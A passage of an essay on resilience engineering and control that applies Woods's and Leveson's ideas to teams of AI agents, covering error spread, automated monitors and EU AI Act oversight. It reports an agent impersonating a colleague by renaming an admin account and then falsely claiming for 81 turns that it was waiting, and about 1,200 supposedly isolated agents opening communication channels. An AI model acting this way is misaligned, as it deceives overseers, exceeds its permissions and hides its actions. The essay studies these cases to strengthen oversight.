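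Woods's "proto-theorems" are not theorems in the sense that Ashby's law is one. The early propositions follow almost directly from the assumptions, so almost any organisation would fit them. The claims about neighbours, the two kinds of capacity and misjudgement are more substantive, and evidence could more easily contradict them.

Moerman and colleagues tested the theory on the Fyra V250, a high-speed train meant to link Amsterdam and Brussels. Services began on 9 December 2012, years late, and ended on 17 January 2013, after ice tore a base plate off one train and other trains kept breaking down. The railway had cancelled the older service on the route and had no fallback. To pass on the risk, the operators had also bought the trains under a contract that left design and construction to the supplier, but this gave them little chance to monitor or influence the work.

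The researchers coded 430 items from a parliamentary inquiry, internal memos and other records, and selected 176 that were relevant to the theory. They divided the ten propositions into 24 patterns and found 21 of them in the case. For example, the organisations were too optimistic in every phase, as the last proposition would predict, and the supplier did not share everything it knew about defects.

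The three missing patterns matter because they are among the theory's most distinctive ideas. Nobody on the project recognised capacity for manoeuvre as a quantity or treated risk as depending on how much of it remained, and the researchers found no evidence of two distinct kinds of capacity. Moerman and colleagues explain that there is still no way to measure capacity for manoeuvre, and suggest that organisations make it a performance indicator.

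The study also covers only one project, which the researchers chose because it had failed. One researcher did all the coding, and the team did not test any rival theory against the records. A successful train project might show just as many of the 21 patterns, since it too would have limits, surprises and partial views. The case therefore shows that the theory can be used to describe a failure, but not that it can be used to distinguish failures from successes.

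Longer observation would help too. In *Sustained Adaptability*, Schraagen (2017) describes Dutch rail signallers who discussed their shifts using a display of workload, performance and safety margins. They increasingly analysed their work over a week. The theory concerns adaptation over months or years, though, and Schraagen points out that one week cannot show whether the signallers would keep adapting for that long.

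### Leveson's case for enforced constraints

In its recommendations after the Fyra project, the inquiry strongly favoured a "system integrator", a central body with control over the whole. That is closer to the approach of Nancy Leveson, who set out the four conditions for control. In her account, accidents happen when nobody enforces the constraints that keep a system safe. She says engineers should derive these constraints from the hazards and assign each one to a controller in a designed hierarchy. Each level limits what the level below may do, and needs feedback to check that the limits hold.

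At the airport, the hazard is that two aircraft could meet on the ground, so the constraint is that no program may assign an occupied gate. Engineers build a check into the gate program, managers make sure nobody switches it off, and the regulator audits the managers. A gate coordinator who doesn't know why the check is there may bypass it to clear a queue and save ten minutes.

In *Safety III*, Leveson argues against Hollnagel's Safety-II proposal that safety work should concentrate on how people adapt so that things go right. She agrees that resilience, flexibility and adaptability are important goals, but argues that engineers must build them into the system as a whole. She sees relying on operators to supply them as a return to old practices from industries that had many accidents and usually blamed the operators. She expects this reliance to cause unnecessary accidents, particularly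 if it takes money and attention away from engineering.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is good evidence that enforced constraints work. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. After the loss of USS *Thresher* in 1963, it set strict requirements for keeping water out and surfacing after a flood, and enforced them with inspections. It has not since lost a submarine certified under the programme. But SUBSAFE deals with a narrow hazard that engineers understand well and changes little from year to year.

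Woods's *Resilience is a Verb* offers a kind of reply to Leveson's critique, although he published it two years earlier. He argues that no plan can cover every event in a changing world. When a surprise exposes a gap in the plan, managers tend to see the problem as people deviating from it, and press them harder to comply. People then take less initiative for fear of punishment, hide the workarounds that keep the system going, and retreat into their own roles when others need help. Woods accepts that when units take initiative without direction, they fragment and work at cross-purposes.

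A hierarchy also depends on the information that reaches its upper levels. Flach and colleagues describe the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, where workers complained to management and sent the regulator about 50 allegations a year. The regulator became more active in 1996, partly because *Time* magazine was preparing a story. Leveson could fairly answer that this hierarchy was working badly, since her design requires feedback. But Woods argues that pressure to comply tends to damage that feedback, so a designer has to protect it.

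Woods's reply does not answer part of her case. She complains that Hollnagel attributes to engineers beliefs they do not hold, such as that designers can foresee everything, when engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". Woods does not show that good engineers ignore surprise. He relies on case studies of successful adaptation, which do not show how often improvised responses make things worse.

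### Which systems favour which approach

Leveson and Woods agree on more than the dispute suggests. Both treat safety as a property of the whole system, reject blaming operators, and expect events that nobody foresaw. They differ mainly over how far a system should depend on people changing its rules during an event. The answer depends on the hazard:

| | Favours enforced constraints | Favours local discretion |
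|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Known and stable | New or changing |
| A wrong action | Cannot be undone | Is cheap to reverse |
| Information needed | Lies in other layers | Is clearest on the spot |
| Example | Keeping water out of a submarine | Diagnosing an unfamiliar software outage |

Many systems need both fixed limits and room for human judgment. Engineers at a cloud service may try several remedies during an outage, but they should not be able to delete every backup. A broker needs a fixed limit to stop a faulty order router in time, and people who are free to investigate why it failed. The hardest cases are those in which a wrong action cannot be undone and the people on the spot have the necessary information, as in a damaged aircraft.

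American aviation law handles that case by letting the pilot in command break any of the general operating rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, as far as the emergency demands. The pilot must explain this in writing if the regulator asks. The same regulation makes the pilot responsible for the flight. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports the engineer's warning that a pilot can delegate authority to automation, and take it back, but cannot delegate that responsibility.

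Such a rule is harder to write for linked layers. When a pilot breaks a rule, it mostly affects one aircraft and nearby traffic, which air traffic controllers can clear away, but a gate coordinator who does so may use up the last margin of an airline whose staff are not in the room. A rule for coordinators would have to specify whose margin they may use and how quickly they must tell the affected airline.

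## Applying the criteria to teams of AI agents

AI agents may soon share the work of the people whose actions use up another layer's margin. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, which is software trained to produce text. It chooses tools, observes the results and adjusts its next action over many steps. In a team, one agent might plan the work, several carry out parts of it and another check the result.

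The criteria for control come from studies of aircraft, plants and grids, where most automation follows fixed rules, but the criteria don't depend on fixed rules. Someone responsible for a team of AI agents still needs a goal, a means of action, observation, enough time, and a model that covers the dependencies that matter. The difficulty of meeting these criteria is different for agents than for fixed-rule automation.

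### What agents change

Agents choose their own intermediate steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. No rule required it to rename an account, so a what's-next diagram calculated from rules could not have shown the step in advance.

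Such steps can also be hard to undo. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. An agent that retries a task writes a new request, so software that blocks duplicate requests may not recognise the second one as a duplicate.

Agents can form links that nobody designed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 and found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. The operators were therefore wrong about how the agents depended on one another. The design had no links between them, but 1,200 agents in contact can form up to 719,400 pairs. Agents can create these links after an inspection, whereas the link that Knight Capital's staff missed was in the code before trading began, and an inspection could have found it.

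A team of agents can also write faster than a person can read. If 50 agents each write 200 words a minute, a supervisor who reads 250 words a minute can read only one-fortieth of their output. Even with complete records, the supervisor would observe very little of the team's work.

### Woods's argument

In December 2025, Woods argued that designers of AI agents are concentrating on the wrong thing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

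1. As software becomes more capable, people delegate more authority to it.
2. Software agents will sometimes misbehave, because they can act correctly on a model of the world that doesn't match the world they are in.
3. The more an agent can do, the larger the consequences when it misbehaves.
4. Modern systems are distributed and layered, so a breakdown in one layer can take away services from people who seem to have nothing to do with it, as the AWS outage did.
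5. Designers therefore have to design and test how people and agents coordinate when events disrupt their work, and how they resume while some of the effects linger.

The third premise concerns the size of the consequences, not how often they occur. If a more capable agent misbehaves a tenth as often but does five times as much damage each time, the expected loss falls by half. However, the worst single loss is five times larger, and a layer with little slack may not be able to absorb it.

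Woods's claim that all challenges in these systems are ones of coordination is stronger than the conclusion needs. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of agent teams to their origins and found that most started as ordinary mistakes by one agent. In 71 runs the fault began in an agent's goals, plans or information, and in only 11 did it begin in messages, handoffs or other shared records.

The events that followed support Woods better. The typical fault entered about a fifth of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. At least one agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the error.

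The last figure is weaker evidence against the teams than it looks, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. A team that removed its error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The researchers also used an AI model, Claude, to annotate the records, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them.

Their search of the raw logs, which did not depend on that annotation, found that a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs of one team design. In each case, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The output gave an operator no reason to suspect that anything had stopped, just as FirstEnergy's operators had no warning in 2003 that their alarms had failed.

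### How errors spread between agents

In experiments, researchers can plant the same error in different teams, which they can't do when studying failed runs. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agent teams built with six common frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer.

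In teams with one coordinating agent, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent in both frameworks tested. An error that began with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other, because the coordinator acts as a barrier to workers' errors.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model to the spread of errors. In each round, an agent has probability β of adopting the error from another agent whose messages it reads, and probability δ of dropping an error it already holds. For teams without a coordinator, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Suppose one agent in a team of five holds the error and the other four read its messages. On average, 4 × 0.37 = 1.48 of them adopt it in the next round, so the number holding it rises from 1 to about 2.5. Even if every agent dropped its error after a single round, the number would still rise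 to 1.48. Self-correction alone therefore can't stop the early growth in such a team. Designers have to make agents less ready to adopt claims, or have each agent read messages from fewer others.

The researchers also argue that late corrections are harder. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps, the agents had already produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. But this measure counts work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if every correction were equally easy.

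Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured the effect on final answers instead. They ran six team designs with three Qwen language models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the same error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did.

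A single planted error took over most of Xie and colleagues' teams but barely affected Yu and colleagues' answers. Differences in study design probably explain much of this apparent conflict. Xie and colleagues put the error in an agent's instructions, which agents tend to obey, and counted how many agents relied on it. Yu and colleagues put it in one agent's input and scored the team's answer, which can be right even if some members are misled. Both results suggest that the main danger is an error that every agent receives, much as one faulty sensor misled several systems on the Ethiopian aircraft.

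Errors can also shrink as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 short chains in which each agent revised the work of those before it. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions made answers more cautious but not more accurate.

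Agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 2,677 records in which a group reached its decision in a flawed way. In 1,913 of these, the agents agreed too early, without independently checking the answer. Adding more agents may not help. One reason, given in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, all three miss only one error in a thousand, but if they always miss the same errors, they miss one in ten.

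Operators could perhaps forecast some of this. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent altered an incoming error, then combined the measurements along the team's known connections. Their predictions of how strongly each team would respond had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the connections. Their method can't account for unknown connections, so it would have been little use for agents wrongly believed to be isolated.

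All three experiments were very different from control-room work. The agents mostly answered questions or solved short set problems, and nobody supervised them while a physical process moved towards its limits. Some of the teams were also poor at the task from the start. In one of Yu and colleagues' designs, accuracy fell from 38 per cent to 8, and few operators would rely on a team that was right 38 per cent of the time. The comparisons between designs are therefore more useful than the rates. In a test of the kind Woods wants, agents and people would handle a runway closure together, and the experimenters would then reopen the runway early to see whether the team could recover.

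### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already contains a requirement for human oversight, in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some AI used in electricity supply. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, matches several of the conditions for control:

| Condition | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|
| Goal | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
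| Model | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations |
| Observation | Overseers can monitor its operation, detect anomalies and interpret its output |
| Action | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state |
| Time | No separate requirement, though oversight must be effective while the system is in use |
| Dependencies | No requirement |
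| Remaining capacity to respond | No requirement |

The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. The engineering lists of conditions do not include this requirement.

Its main gap is that it treats one system at a time. If a company sells a team of agents as a single product, the overseer's duties presumably cover the whole team. If agents from three companies interact in a network, each may have a competent overseer with a working stop button, while nobody oversees what the agents do together. Stopping one agent may also be safe for that agent but leave the others waiting for its work.

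Other parts of the Act come closer to addressing dependencies between systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Both duties fall on the provider, who could discover a dangerous link by carrying them out, but neither gives the operator a way to see the links during an emergency.

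It is also unclear how to show that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards for "effective" oversight remain hard to define and that testing for compliance will be complex. The assessor's questions about dependencies, effects, other actors and remaining responses could form part of a test, because the predictions an overseer makes in answering them can be marked right or wrong.

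Article 14 does not apply yet because the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. If a type of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, suppliers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change its design.

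### Control without following every step

One could object that this requires too much of operators. Pilots can be in control without tracking each correction an autopilot makes. On this view, an operator can control a thousand agents by limiting what each may do and having software monitor them, and needs to step in only when the software reports a problem.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, similarly calls a system governable if authorised people or supervisory mechanisms can observe it, constrain it, interrupt it and transfer control. There is some evidence that automated supervision of agents works. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for correction. Whether it was set to check all, some or none of the uncertain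 claims against outside evidence, it kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. Wang and colleagues judged that independent checkers reading the ignored evidence could have caught many of the failures they studied, though they did not test this.

The objection is right that operators cannot read every step, but they can meet the criteria without doing so if they can predict the effects that matter and respond in time. Automated supervision can help with both, but the operator still has to secure several things.

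Operators still need to know when the monitor fails, and to have people available for what it misses. If 200 runs a day contain an error and the monitor stops 89 per cent of them, 22 get through. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may also miss the same errors they do. The robotics survey acknowledges that monitoring and human intervention offer limited protection when detection comes too late, or when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. It adds that no response is safe in every case; for example, a robot that stops immediately may drop the load it is carrying.

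Limiting each agent separately also doesn't ensure that the team's combined actions stay manageable. Suppose 20 agents may each reassign two gates an hour without approval. Together they can reassign 40 gates an hour, but the ground staff can handle only 15. A shared limit of 15 would protect the staff even if the agents had formed links that nobody knew about, as long as every reassignment had to pass through the program that counts them. An advantage of bounded permissions is that the operator can contain an effect without understanding how the agents produced it.

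However, the shared limit doesn't determine which 15 flights should move. When a runway closes, the airport may need 30 reassignments in an hour, and the agents will reach the limit just when their help is most useful. Someone then has to decide whether to raise the limit, which requires knowing how many extra ground staff are available and which flights will miss their crews if the gates stay as they are.
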